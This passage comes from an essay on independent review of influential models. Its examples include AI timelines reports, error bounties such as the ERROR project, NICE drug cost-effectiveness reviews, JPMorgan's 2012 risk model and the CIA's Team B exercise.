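Davidson's next model, released in early 2023, simulated how AI that automates research could speed up AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 reply to titotal, Kokotajlo wrote that some of the model's key parameters had been far off. Correcting them moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. He gave this as an example of how normal large corrections are in the field, but didn't identify the parameters or say who had found the problem.

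It is unclear from that remark whether earlier reviewers had missed those parameters or had questioned them without success. The old values may have been mistakes, or guesses that were reasonable until later evidence appeared. Recoding the model would probably not have helped, because the programmer would have copied the parameters, as the programmers who translated World3 did.

### Critics whom nobody commissioned

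Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the basic approach of Cotra's report. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an engineered system will need, because the two work so differently. If he is right, changing Cotra's parameters would not fix the forecast.

Alexander's retrospective defended much of the report because AI had advanced with computing power, as Cotra expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replied that Yudkowsky's objection still stood. It argued that estimating the computation needed was the hard part, and that Cotra had got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo had kept the rest of her approach but replaced the biological estimates with his own.

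It's impossible to tell from the late date alone whether the estimate for the biology or the one for the algorithms was wrong. In the example above, reducing the computation needed by a factor of 10,000 would shorten the wait from 34 years to 23, almost the same effect as faster algorithms. Someone would have to check the two estimates separately.

Hanson, Soares and other invited reviewers attacked the structure, as did uninvited critics. The most detailed work came from critics who had chosen the subject themselves. One of them, titotal, whom nobody had commissioned, ran the AI 2027 program. A member of the AI 2027 team later recalled that almost nobody who received its timelines paper before publication had looked at it, and that no reviewer had raised titotal's criticisms.

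One outside team reached a more favourable verdict. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* examined forecasts that Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had based partly on these reports. The team judged that his forecasts followed reasonably from the reports, but did not analyse the commissioned reviews. It therefore mainly checked Karnofsky's reasoning from the reports, and could easily have missed an error in them.

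### Paying reviewers through a third party

The Unjournal, a nonprofit led by the economist David Reinstein, separates reviewers from the researchers and the users of the research. It chooses the work and the evaluators, then publishes the evaluators' reports and ratings alongside any response from the researchers. It pays at least $200 for an evaluation, or $400 to experienced evaluators, and aims for an average of at least $450. Evaluators can stay anonymous, and researchers pay nothing.

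A researcher who dislikes an evaluation cannot withhold the fee or stop publication, so these evaluations are considerably more independent than reviews organised by a report's own publisher. They are not fully independent, because the money comes from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk.

One of its evaluations covers *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Benjamin Jones cited the paper in his review of Davidson when explaining his own doubts about explosive growth. Seth Benzell gave it 80 out of 100 overall and suggested that it cover more fully how people decide to save. Philip Trammell gave it 92. Their comments can help readers judge the paper but came too late to improve the published version.

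Trammell had also reviewed drafts of Davidson's report in depth. The few people who know this subject well often review, cite and advise one another, and paying them through a separate organisation does not remove these ties.

### Sympathetic reviewers or scarce knowledge

Critics of Open Philanthropy could argue that a funder will choose reviewers who already think as it does. The choice of some reviewers supports this. Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed both Davidson's growth report and Carlsmith's report, and also worked for the FTX Future Fund. Two other reviewers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, later worked together on AI 2027.

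The reviewers' estimates don't suggest that Open Philanthropy selected people for agreeing with it. Most of Carlsmith's public reviewers thought the risk was lower than he did. Dietrich Vollrath, one of the growth economists, put the chance of explosive growth at roughly zero, and Open Philanthropy published his review. But the reviewers did mostly consider the question worth hours of work, since people who think it silly are unlikely to accept an invitation to review.

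In 2022 a critic argued that new experts had little reason to write unless they knew why earlier experts' objections had failed. The critic counted all three reviews of Davidson's first report and two of the three growth economists' reviews as strongly negative, yet Open Philanthropy's leaders had become more confident in their broader view. Davidson replied that he had answered each review publicly. He thought the critic had overstated how negative the reviews were, and pointed out that the quoted complaints from Hájek and Strasser and from Halpern were about precision, not about whether the estimate was too high or too low. But he agreed that the two economists thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. In his public replies he explained why he still disagreed with them, but not what evidence would change the funder's mind.

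The best argument for choosing insiders is that few other people know enough about AI. That is a good reason to ask AI researchers about training and algorithms, but a weaker one for having them review the other parts of these reports. Jones could judge growth rates, Hanson could question a probability model, and superforecasters could estimate how institutions would respond to a disaster. A funder could give each part to a different specialist and let an outside body choose the specialists.

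At a workshop in April 2026, The Unjournal (2026) discussed paying reviewers for about an hour's work on a single crucial point. In that time, a reviewer might notice that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one study and ask her to show the forecast with a faster rate, but could not assess her whole framework. Another proposal was fast review of AI companies' technical reports, which usually appear without peer review.

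## Bounties and prizes for finding errors

A bounty pays people only for finding errors, whereas The Unjournal pays its evaluators whether or not they find anything wrong. Technology companies such as Microsoft and Google have long rewarded outsiders who report security flaws in their products, and some researchers now do the same for errors in scientific work.

A sponsor can pay a fixed amount for each verified mistake, or offer a prize for the argument that most changes its mind. Fixed payments suit simple errors, because both sides can usually agree that something is an error. A prize for changing the sponsor's mind can also reward a challenge to a judgement call, but the sponsor then decides whether the challenge succeeded.

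### When it pays to look

For someone who only wants the money, searching for errors is worthwhile if

chance of finding an error × chance that the judge accepts it × reward > hours of work × value of an hour

Forty hours of searching for errors at $50 an hour costs $2,000, so a $500 reward would not cover the time even if the searcher were certain to win it. If the searcher has a 50% chance of finding an error and an 80% chance of having it accepted, the reward has to exceed $5,000 for the search to be profitable on average.

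Small bounties draw mostly people who have other reasons to look for errors. The $500 awards for criticism of AI 2027, for example, were probably worth much less than the critics' time. One of the best-known errors in economics was found without a bounty. European governments had used a 2010 paper on government debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff to justify austerity. As Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) recounts, a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment and found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but stood by their overall conclusion.

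People who look for errors for reasons other than a bounty may check some papers more than others. Students need papers with available data, and rivals prefer papers whose conclusions they dislike. The psychologist Ruben Arslan noticed something similar in his own work. He received one submission through an anonymous form for reporting his mistakes, and got more corrections by annoying people.

### One researcher's price list

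Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, set aside €2,500 to pay for errors in his own research. His main prices were:

| What the reader finds | Payment |
|---|---|
| A missing citation | A beer |
| Code that does not run without adjustment | €10 |
| A reasonable alternative analysis that substantially changes an estimate | €20 |
| A coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
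| A better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
| A coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| A coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

Arslan's bounty pays half as much for overturning a conclusion with a better method as for overturning it by finding a coding error. He explained that the amounts partly reflect how objectively he could settle a claim, because large sums for arguable points would tempt both sides to bargain. This is a sensible way to avoid quarrels, but it gives readers the weakest incentive to challenge judgement calls, which is where a choice made to get a preferred result would be.

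Arslan judges the claims himself. He promised to pay within two months or argue why the reported problem was not an error, and to post a note either way. An unfair refusal could embarrass him because it would be public, but the person who reported the problem has nobody to appeal to. Even the top reward covers only eight hours of work at €50 an hour.

### The ERROR project

In February 2024 Arslan, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey launched ERROR, a larger programme based at the University of Bern that checks influential papers in psychology and related fields. The university gave it 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) for four years, and the organisers planned 100 reviews.

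A reviewer receives up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors, up to 2,500 francs. The errors can be in the code, statistics or citations, or they can be mismatches between the code and the written description. The paper's authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

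The guaranteed fee makes it much easier for a reviewer to break even. If the work takes 40 hours at 50 francs an hour, a reviewer who gets the full fee still needs an expected bonus of 1,000 francs, which a 40% chance of the largest bonus would provide. Without the fee, the reviewer would need an 80% chance.

According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the project selects the papers and the reviewers and rules on how serious the errors are. This makes the reviewers much more independent than those a modeller recruits. One of the organisers wrote in a comment under *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that authors cannot nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers.

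The first review was of a paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa. He told The Transmitter, in *Bounty hunting for blunders*, that he had gone to college with Elson and that they discussed which of his papers to use. Wessel wanted one he had written alone, so that a serious error could not hurt a former student who was still looking for a permanent job.

The reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford, focused on the paper's survey of earlier studies and checked 10% of them. He found wrongly copied values, overlooked studies and a coding mistake in one figure, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees check every study in the survey, and they found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel estimated a 96% chance that at least one error had survived ERROR's review, so a verdict of "minor errors" refers only to the errors a reviewer found.

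### What the reviewers found

By July 2025, about 17 months after the launch, ERROR had published four complete reviews, though its plan required about two a month. One of them found a major error in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues on killings by American police.

Hehman and colleagues compared regions of the United States using the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words and pictures. They reported that police used lethal force against Black people more disproportionately in regions where White residents showed more implicit racial prejudice and stereotyping, and that demographic differences between the regions did not explain this.

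The trouble was the measure of disproportion. According to the *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)*, the analysis used a difference between proportions, which did not effectively adjust for the size of the Black population. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose police everywhere kill Black residents at twice the rate of other residents. If p is the Black share of the population, the Black share of those killed is

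2p ÷ (1 + p)

This gives 9.5% in a region where 5% of residents are Black, a difference of 4.5 percentage points, and 46% in a region where 30% are Black, a difference of 16 points. The measure is more than three times as high in the second region, although the police treat people the same way in both. Anything that tends to accompany a large Black population could then appear to predict police killings.

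When the analysis accounted for population properly, the link with racial prejudice was no longer statistically significant. The link remained for a second test, which measured whether people associate Black faces with weapons. ERROR recommended that Hehman and colleagues ask the journal for a correction.

This case shows that a bounty can uncover a flaw in a model's structure, not only typing or coding errors. The reviewer showed that the form of the model could not support the paper's claim that its result held after accounting for demographics. The reviewer could test the model against this claim because the paper had stated it. AI 2027's 10% shortening per doubling would be harder to challenge, because the forecast gives no reason for it that a reviewer could test.

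Other reports were milder:

- The *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* recommended a correction for moderate errors. They affected a large proportion of the results, probably only slightly, and left the core conclusions standing.
- The *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* describes a reviewer who had to update and repair old code before reproducing the main results. The remaining errors were minor, and the authors promised to publish clean data and working code.

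The *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* is the most useful of these for judging forecasts. Joel and colleagues had used machine learning to predict who would be attracted to whom. Their reviewer, Florian Pargent, found small slips, such as a count of 38 predictors where there were 40, and objected that their way of estimating accuracy made the model look better than it was. ERROR still rated the errors as minor, because Joel and colleagues had also tested the model on a separate group of people and reported the lower accuracy they found there. Without that test, Pargent's objection might have changed readers' conclusions. The same kind of choice could be much more serious in a long-range forecast, because a forecaster looking decades ahead has no separate group to test on.

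### Papers that nobody can check

ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree. By August 2024 the organisers had selected 134 papers and obtained consent for 17 (13%). Most of the other authors did not reply. Some had lost their data, and others said that the law prevented them from sharing it.

Elson defended the rule as practical. Reviewers usually need data and code that only the authors have, and he thought researchers would tolerate the project better if it asked permission. He acknowledged that many highly cited papers would therefore go unchecked.

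Requiring authors' consent could also make the literature look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 27 of the 134 papers, or 20%, contained a major error. If 15% of authors with sound papers agreed to a review, but only 4% of those with faulty papers did, ERROR would review 16 sound papers and one faulty one, and the apparent rate of major errors would be 6%. Nobody knows whether authors behave this way, and most of those with faulty papers probably don't know about the errors. But careful authors who keep their data in order are likely to be more willing than others to agree. The chance of an extra 250 francs for a good result is little compensation for the risk of a public finding that a well-known paper was wrong.

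In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues describe two main goals for ERROR. One is to estimate how common different errors are. The other is to compare the cost of looking for errors with the cost of leaving them, including grants for later research that builds on them. The reviews can show that a paid specialist finds errors that ordinary peer review missed, but they can't give a reliable error rate for papers whose authors refused to take part or never answered.

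A bounty programme does not need consent from a forecaster who has already published the code and inputs. Rege's *The case for a bug bounty in ML* proposes a programme for machine-learning papers that would not ask for consent, since the papers' code, models and test data are often public. It would pay about $5,000 to $50,000 per finding and cost $3 million to $5 million for 100 papers, which is 10 to 17 times as much per paper as ERROR planned to spend.

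Rege also warns that reviewers would pick the papers that are easiest to check. Researchers who published everything would attract most of the criticism, and others might respond by publishing less. For forecasts, a sponsor could avoid this by choosing models for their influence and making code release a condition of funding.

### The shortage of reviewers

ERROR also had difficulty finding reviewers. Hussey told Nature that reviewers may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because they have to know which errors are likely. They must also have no conflict of interest. Many of the people who qualify are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who could damage their careers by criticising someone senior.

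A junior researcher deciding whether to look for errors has to weigh the bounty against the risk of losing a job. Wessel thought $1,000 might persuade a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year to look for an error in a prominent paper. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is about 34 hours' pay, which would not make up for a lost job. Hussey has tried to increase the number of searchers by teaching a master's course on error detection, which helps with the shortage of skill but does not protect junior critics.

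AI could change the economics of error bounties more than higher fees would. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors AI systems detect in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, one system found 99% in the part of the test with a single error per paper. The lowest cost of detecting half the errors had fallen to about a ninetieth of its level a year earlier.

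If an AI system cuts a search from 40 hours to two, the searcher's time, at $50 an hour, costs $100 instead of $2,000. A $500 bounty then becomes attractive to anyone with more than a 20% chance of winning it.

The work shifts from finding errors to judging reports of them. The 99% figure is the share of errors the system caught, and it doesn't measure how many of its reports were wrong. Suppose a sponsor receives 200 reports, of which 20 are correct, and judging each one takes an hour and costs $50. The sponsor would spend $10,000 on judging and another $10,000 on rewards. Modellers would do better to run such a system themselves before publication, then offer a bounty for any errors it missed. Arslan already pays more for errors in drafts than in published papers, because a draft is easier to correct.

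### Prizes for changing the sponsor's mind

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, recommends programmes partly by modelling how much good they do per dollar. In its 2022 Change Our Mind contest, it invited outsiders to criticise those models.

GiveWell rewarded a critique from the Happier Lives Institute about treatment for intestinal worms. GiveWell's model assumed that treated children would earn more as adults, and that this gain would stay constant throughout their working lives. The institute argued that follow-up surveys pointed to a gain that shrank over time.

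The effect of such a change depends heavily on the rate of decline. If the gain starts at $100 a year and lasts 40 years, then

total gain = $100 × [1 − (1 − d)^40] ÷ d

where d is the fraction by which it shrinks each year. With no decline, the total is $4,000. A decline of 1% a year reduces it to about $3,310, and a decline of 3% reduces it to about $2,350. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the usual discount for benefits that arrive later.)

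A bounty for coding errors would not have covered this criticism, because a spreadsheet that carries a constant gain forward for 40 years can be working exactly as its makers intended. The critics had to question that modelling choice, and GiveWell had to be willing to pay for such criticism.

Open Philanthropy used the same principle in 2023 for its AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for essays on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The foundation had already commissioned reviews of its reports on these subjects. Unlike with a commissioned review, the sponsor of a contest does not choose its critics, so it may hear from people it would not have thought to invite, though it still chooses who wins.

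Contests are also a cheap way to buy a lot of work. If 100 people each spend 40 hours competing for a single $20,000 prize, and their time is worth $50 an hour, they contribute $200,000 worth of work. An entrant with an average chance of winning puts in $2,000 worth of time for an expected return of $200. Like small bounties, contests therefore rely on people who want something besides the money, such as influence over the sponsor or a job in its field.

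### Who decides that an error is an error

A modeller who promises to pay for mistakes can pay for every slip and reject every complaint about an assumption without breaking the promise. If critics expect this, they will look for slips. The modeller could then truthfully report having paid for every error anyone proved, although nobody had been paid to examine the choices that determined the headline result.

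With a mind-change prize, the sponsor's existing views affect which criticism is worth writing. Suppose an entrant can argue either that a forecast is a few years too early or that its whole method is unsound, and either argument would cost $2,000 to write. If the judges have a 20% chance of rewarding the first and a 5% chance of rewarding the second, the expected winnings from a $20,000 prize are $4,000 and $1,000. Only the milder argument is worth writing, even if the other is correct. A sponsor that chose its assumptions to get the answer it wanted may reject criticism of them for the same reason.

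Judges can show how much they changed their minds by writing down their estimates before and after reading the entries. But if their estimates stay the same, outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism was weak or the judges were stubborn.

Rege would have a panel of three senior researchers, different for each claim, judge the finding instead of either side, and would give the original authors a right to reply. This would work best where the terms give the panel something to check rather than a judgement call. For example, a sponsor could pay anyone who shows that another published value for one input moves the forecast by more than two years. The critic would not have to prove the original value wrong. Arslan's €20 payment for a reasonable alternative that changes an estimate works in much the same way, though the amount is too small to attract anyone for the money.

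Rege expects that some claims would never be resolved, even with a panel, and wants the programme to publish those too because they may be its most interesting results.

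## Review required by regulators

The sponsor of a bounty decides which work to open to critics and which criticisms to pay for. A drug company that wants a national health service to buy its product has much less control over the review. In England, for example, the company must give a working model to reviewers it did not choose, who can change the model's assumptions. Banks face related rules, as do firms that model hurricane damage.

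Reviewers in these systems have examined hundreds of models, so their records can show patterns that a single case can't. In the drug records, few of the serious problems are arithmetic errors, and the reviewers' figures are usually less favourable to the company than its own. In the best-documented failure at a bank, reviewers found the model's faults and still approved it.

### How England reviews a drug company's model

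The main output of a company's model is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) gained. The obesity models calculated the same ratio. A drug that costs £20,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a year in full health has a ratio of £40,000 per QALY. A lower ratio makes the drug look like better value.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use. It appoints an outside group, usually from a university, to review each company's submission. Warwick Evidence, at the University of Warwick, reviewed AbbVie's submission for a leukaemia drug, according to *Venetoclax for Treating Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia*. *A Review of Economic Models Submitted to NICE's Technology Appraisal Programme* lists a group from the medical publisher BMJ as the reviewer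 of Sanofi's submission for a diabetes drug.

*Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer* describes the review of one cancer drug. The company supplied its evidence and a confidential working model, and answered the reviewers' questions. The reviewers checked whether the evidence followed NICE's methods, whether the company had interpreted it properly, and whether other evidence or interpretations existed. They then changed key assumptions in the model to see how much the cost-effectiveness ratio changed. *Cenegermin for Treating Neurotrophic Keratitis* reports that the reviewers of an eye treatment also updated the company's search for published studies.

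The NICE committee that makes the recommendation often has several ratios to choose from. *Establishing a reasonable price for an orphan drug* notes that the Scottish committee, by contrast, discusses the company's own estimate in detail, without an alternative estimate from an independent group.

titotal could also change the inputs of AI 2027's program, but its makers decided whether to adopt the result. NICE's committee can adopt the reviewers' ratio against the company's wishes. It also has no need to prove that the company chose an assumption because it was convenient. If another assumption has better support, the committee can simply use that one.

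### Survival after the trial ends

*Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* compared reviews of cancer drugs in England, Canada and Australia. Reviewers criticised the company's estimate of how long patients live in 61% of the English cases, 53% of the Canadian and 44% of the Australian. They also often objected to how companies projected a drug's benefit beyond the end of its trial, though the study gives two different figures for England, 47% and 69%.

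An invented example shows why the years after the trial matter so much. Suppose patients on the old drug die at a steady rate of 0.5 a year, so they survive for 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, years on average. In a two-year trial, patients on the new drug die at a rate of 0.4 a year. If that rate continues after the trial, they survive for 2.5 years on average. The new drug costs £15,000 more per patient, and for simplicity every year of life counts as one QALY.

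The company assumes that the lower death rate lasts for life, while the reviewers assume that patients on either drug die at a rate of 0.5 a year once the trial ends.

| Assumption about the years after the trial | QALYs gained during the trial | QALYs gained afterward | Total | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit continues | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.50 | £30,000 |
| The death rates become equal | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | About £54,000 |

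Both sides agree on what happened in the trial, and neither has made a mistake. But less than a quarter of the benefit the company claims was measured during the trial. If the health service would pay up to £40,000 per QALY, the judgement about how to estimate the rest decides whether patients get the drug.

### Which way the reviewers move the ratio

The pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review assessed cancer drugs for Canada's public health plans. Its economic reviewers reanalysed each company's model and gave a low and a high estimate of the drug's incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* compares these estimates with the companies' own for 73 uses of cancer drugs from 149 submissions.

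The company's ratio was below the reviewers' low estimate in 52 cases, above it in 14 and equal to it in four. The companies' ratios averaged about $134,000 per QALY, compared with $166,000 for the reviewers' low estimates and $365,000 for their high estimates.

If the company's figure had been equally likely to fall on either side of the low estimate, a split as lopsided as 52 to 14 would occur less than once in 100,000 trials. This is much stronger evidence of a lean than nine choices inside one forecast, because one belief can determine several choices in a single model but is less likely to explain submissions for dozens of different drugs.

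The count shows that the two sides differ consistently, but not which is closer to the truth. The same organisation produced all the reviewers' estimates, so if its reviewers were too pessimistic, every comparison would be biased in the same direction. They may also have looked hardest for assumptions that favoured the company. Using their low estimate in the comparison partly addresses this, because that was their most generous figure. Better evidence would come from following patients for longer and checking whose survival estimates were more accurate.

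The reviewers' own range was also wide, with an average high estimate more than twice the average low one. They had the working model and no product to sell, but they still could not settle many of the open questions. A drug's approval may therefore depend on which end of the range the decision-makers prefer.

### Few serious problems were calculation errors

Australia began requiring cost-effectiveness submissions in 1993, according to *Economic analysis*, an article giving the drug industry's view of the system. Hill, Mitchell and Henry (2000), in *Problems with the interpretation of pharmacoeconomic analyses*, examined the 326 major submissions that companies made between 1994 and 1997 and found significant problems in 218 (67%). They counted a problem only if both the government's evaluators and a technical subcommittee thought it had an important bearing on the decision.

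| Type of problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about how well the drug worked compared with alternatives | 154 |
| Modelling, including clinical assumptions and cost estimates | 71 |
| Disagreement over which treatment to compare the drug with | 15 |
| Serious calculation errors | 9 |

Calculation errors made up less than 4% of the 249 problems, so a reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have missed nearly all the problems that mattered to the decision. Smaller errors may have been common, but the study left out any that were unlikely to affect the decision.

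Hill and colleagues considered 159 of the problems avoidable. This suggests many did not come from unavoidable gaps in the science, but it does not show whether the companies were careless or had made choices that suited them. The people who judged the problems also worked within the system whose value the study supports.

### Effective challenge at banks

Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose, and those estimates affect how much risk their traders may take. In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which made "effective challenge" the guiding principle for checking such models. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

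Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The reviewer should have no stake in whether the model passes, should understand it well enough to find its weaknesses, and should have enough authority that the modellers must respond. A reviewer who lacks any of these may be useless. The economists who doubted Davidson's growth forecast were in much the same position as a reviewer without authority, because nobody had to answer them.

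The guidance applied to every part of a model, including its inputs and reports, and to models bought from other companies. It called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for reviewers to check that the judgements in a model's design were well informed and consistent with published research.

However, the reviewers usually work for the bank. The traders do not choose them, but both groups ultimately answer to the same executives. That makes bank validation less independent than a NICE review.

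### JPMorgan's risk model of 2012

JPMorgan Chase's investment office lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. A new risk model had made the trades look much safer. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructed how the bank came to approve the model.

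The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank's existing method averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. The bank expected to lose more than the VaR on about five days in every 100.

Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, designed the replacement in late 2011. He had never designed a VaR model before. He developed it from other models, and he told the Senate investigators that his instructions for those models were to reduce the investment office's risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. In December his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, sent the head of the office a plan to reduce risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion through changes to models.

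There were legitimate reasons to want a new model. Hagan pointed out that the bank had not lost more than its VaR on any day in the previous year, when it should have done so on 12 or 13 days. If each day had an independent 5% chance of such a loss, a year without one would be extremely unlikely. But bad days tend to cluster, and one calm year is poor evidence about a crisis. The bank maintained that it wanted more accurate results and early compliance with new international rules. The subcommittee accepted that the traders believed the old model overstated their risk, so they could have wanted a lower figure because they thought it would be more accurate.

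On 16 January 2012 the traders' positions pushed the investment office over its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised its overall limit to $140 million instead of ordering the traders to cut back. The email that asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to approve the increase included a prediction that the new model would lower the office's VaR by 44%. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

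The bank's Model Review Group identified mathematical and operational problems, and noted that staff would enter data into spreadsheets by hand, which it called "error prone". It asked for plans to fix the problems, but nobody set deadlines and the office never completed the work. The group also did little testing against past results, because the office lacked the data. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but did not do so with this one.

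The group approved the model on 30 January. The investment office's VaR for 27 January was $66 million under the new model and $132 million under the old one. Hagan was very surprised when investigators later showed him how far the figure had fallen. By 6 April the new model gave $68 million and the old one $192 million.

The bank had considered lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but left it at $95 million. The traders tripled the size of the portfolio by the end of March. In May the bank returned to the old model after finding formula and operational errors (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, 2014). One wrong formula in a spreadsheet had lowered the VaR, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). Regulators later fined the bank about $1 billion over the affair.

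The reviewers spotted the danger in the spreadsheets but did not make the office fix them first. An internal task force found some evidence that pressure had made them hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. Comparing the two models' output could have prompted someone to ask why the estimated risk had halved, even before anyone knew whether the cause was a bug or a different assumption.

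Outside supervision did not help in time. The OCC received copies of internal emails about the new model but asked no questions when the bank approved it. Banks needed the OCC's approval for models that set their legally required capital, but not for models they used for their own risk limits.

The traders' desire for the model to lower the measured risk is unusually well documented, because the Senate investigators obtained the emails in which the traders planned for a lower number. Nobody had carried out a full search of emails in the West Coast rail case. The evidence about the traders does not show that anyone planted the formula error, but people who want a low figure have little reason to investigate when they get one.

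### The 2026 guidance

In April 2026 American supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

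The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, and the supervisors planned to ask for comments on both. The new text does not require a review at least once a year.

It also accepts that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. JPMorgan's managers could have described their limit breach as urgent in January 2012. If they had also restricted how much the traders could buy, the losses would probably have been smaller.

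The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. A VaR model would still count as a model because it uses statistical theory. But a bank might now treat the spreadsheets that feed it as outside the guidance, and JPMorgan's reviewers found some of the most serious problems in such spreadsheets.

### Florida's hurricane models

Insurers in Florida use computer models of hurricane damage to justify their prices. They have a reason to prefer models that project larger losses, because these support higher premiums. *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* generally requires insurers to follow a state commission's standards when they file their rates, although the state's insurance regulators make the final decision.

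The hurricane loss models are proprietary, so the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2021) sends a team to review them on site, including experts in statistics, computing, insurance mathematics and the vulnerability of buildings. The commission also has procedures for trade secrets and appeals. This arrangement could be useful for forecasters who refuse to publish their code, since specialists can question the modellers and examine the model without releasing it to competitors.

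The team can stop a model. In 2007 it told Risk Management Solutions that a new version would not meet the standards, and the company withdrew it to make adjustments (PropertyCasualty360, *Fla. OKs EQECAT, AIR, Delays RMS 6.0 Model*, 2007). The company complained that the commission was not adapting to newer methods. Fixed standards can keep a company from adopting a better method as well as a merely convenient one.

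Another modelling company, AIR Worldwide, had consistently met the standards since the first reviews in 1996, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AIR Hurricane Model Gets Florida Stamp of Approval* (2013). The approvals alone don't show how good its models were, because after 17 years a company also knows what the reviewers look for and can make sure that those parts of the model pass.

### What compulsory review costs

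Thorough review takes skilled people and a lot of time. Hill and colleagues warned that many organisations, including scientific journals, might not have the resources for reviews like Australia's. Someone has to pay the reviewers, and patients may wait longer for a good drug while the company and the reviewers argue about the model.

Hughes's *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport* describes an expensive case in which two teams reviewed the same bank model. His team built a rival model, found it different but not clearly better, and passed the original. The bank's internal validators failed the original after running their usual statistical tests, many of which Hughes thought were irrelevant to the problem. He also warned that reviewers are tempted to reject models because they can always find something to dislike.

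National review bodies differ in what they tend to object to. In the three-country comparison of cancer drugs, Canadian reviewers objected in 44% of cases to the number of years a company's model covered, while English reviewers objected in 8%. Companies can learn these patterns and prepare for them.

Companies can also submit lower estimates because they expect reviewers to raise them. Suppose that reviewers routinely raise every company's cost-effectiveness ratio by 25%. A company that honestly estimates £30,000 per QALY ends up with £37,500, but if it submits £24,000, it ends up with £30,000. Some of the gap between companies' and reviewers' estimates then exists only because companies expect the correction. Reviewers can reduce this incentive by changing particular assumptions for stated reasons instead of raising every ratio by the same percentage.

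Companies may share more with reviewers who promise confidentiality, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge the reviewers. In the same three-country comparison, Australia removed the figures for QALYs gained from 50% of its published reports, England from 42% and Canada from 22%. Without those figures, patient groups or taxpayers who think the reviewers were too harsh or too lenient cannot properly check the cost-effectiveness ratio.

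## Reviews and joint studies by opponents

NICE appoints reviewers who have no product to sell. A government or funder can instead ask people who already think a model is wrong. Opponents have a strong motive to challenge judgement calls that a neutral reviewer might accept, but they may replace them with ones that favour the opposite conclusion. That risk depends largely on whether they write a critique on their own, rebuild the model, or agree on a test with the people they are criticising.

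### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside panels challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces, using the same secret intelligence as its analysts. The panel on Soviet strategic objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, became known as Team B. Its members acknowledged in their report that the organisers had picked people known to take a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies. No panel represented people who thought the CIA too alarmist, and a Senate committee later criticised the exercise for drawing on only one segment of opinion.

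Team B's best criticism was that the CIA was "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as American leaders did. The agency's analysts counted weapons carefully but wrote less about what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. This was a fair challenge to a structural choice in the analysis, and reviewers would not have raised it by checking the weapon counts.

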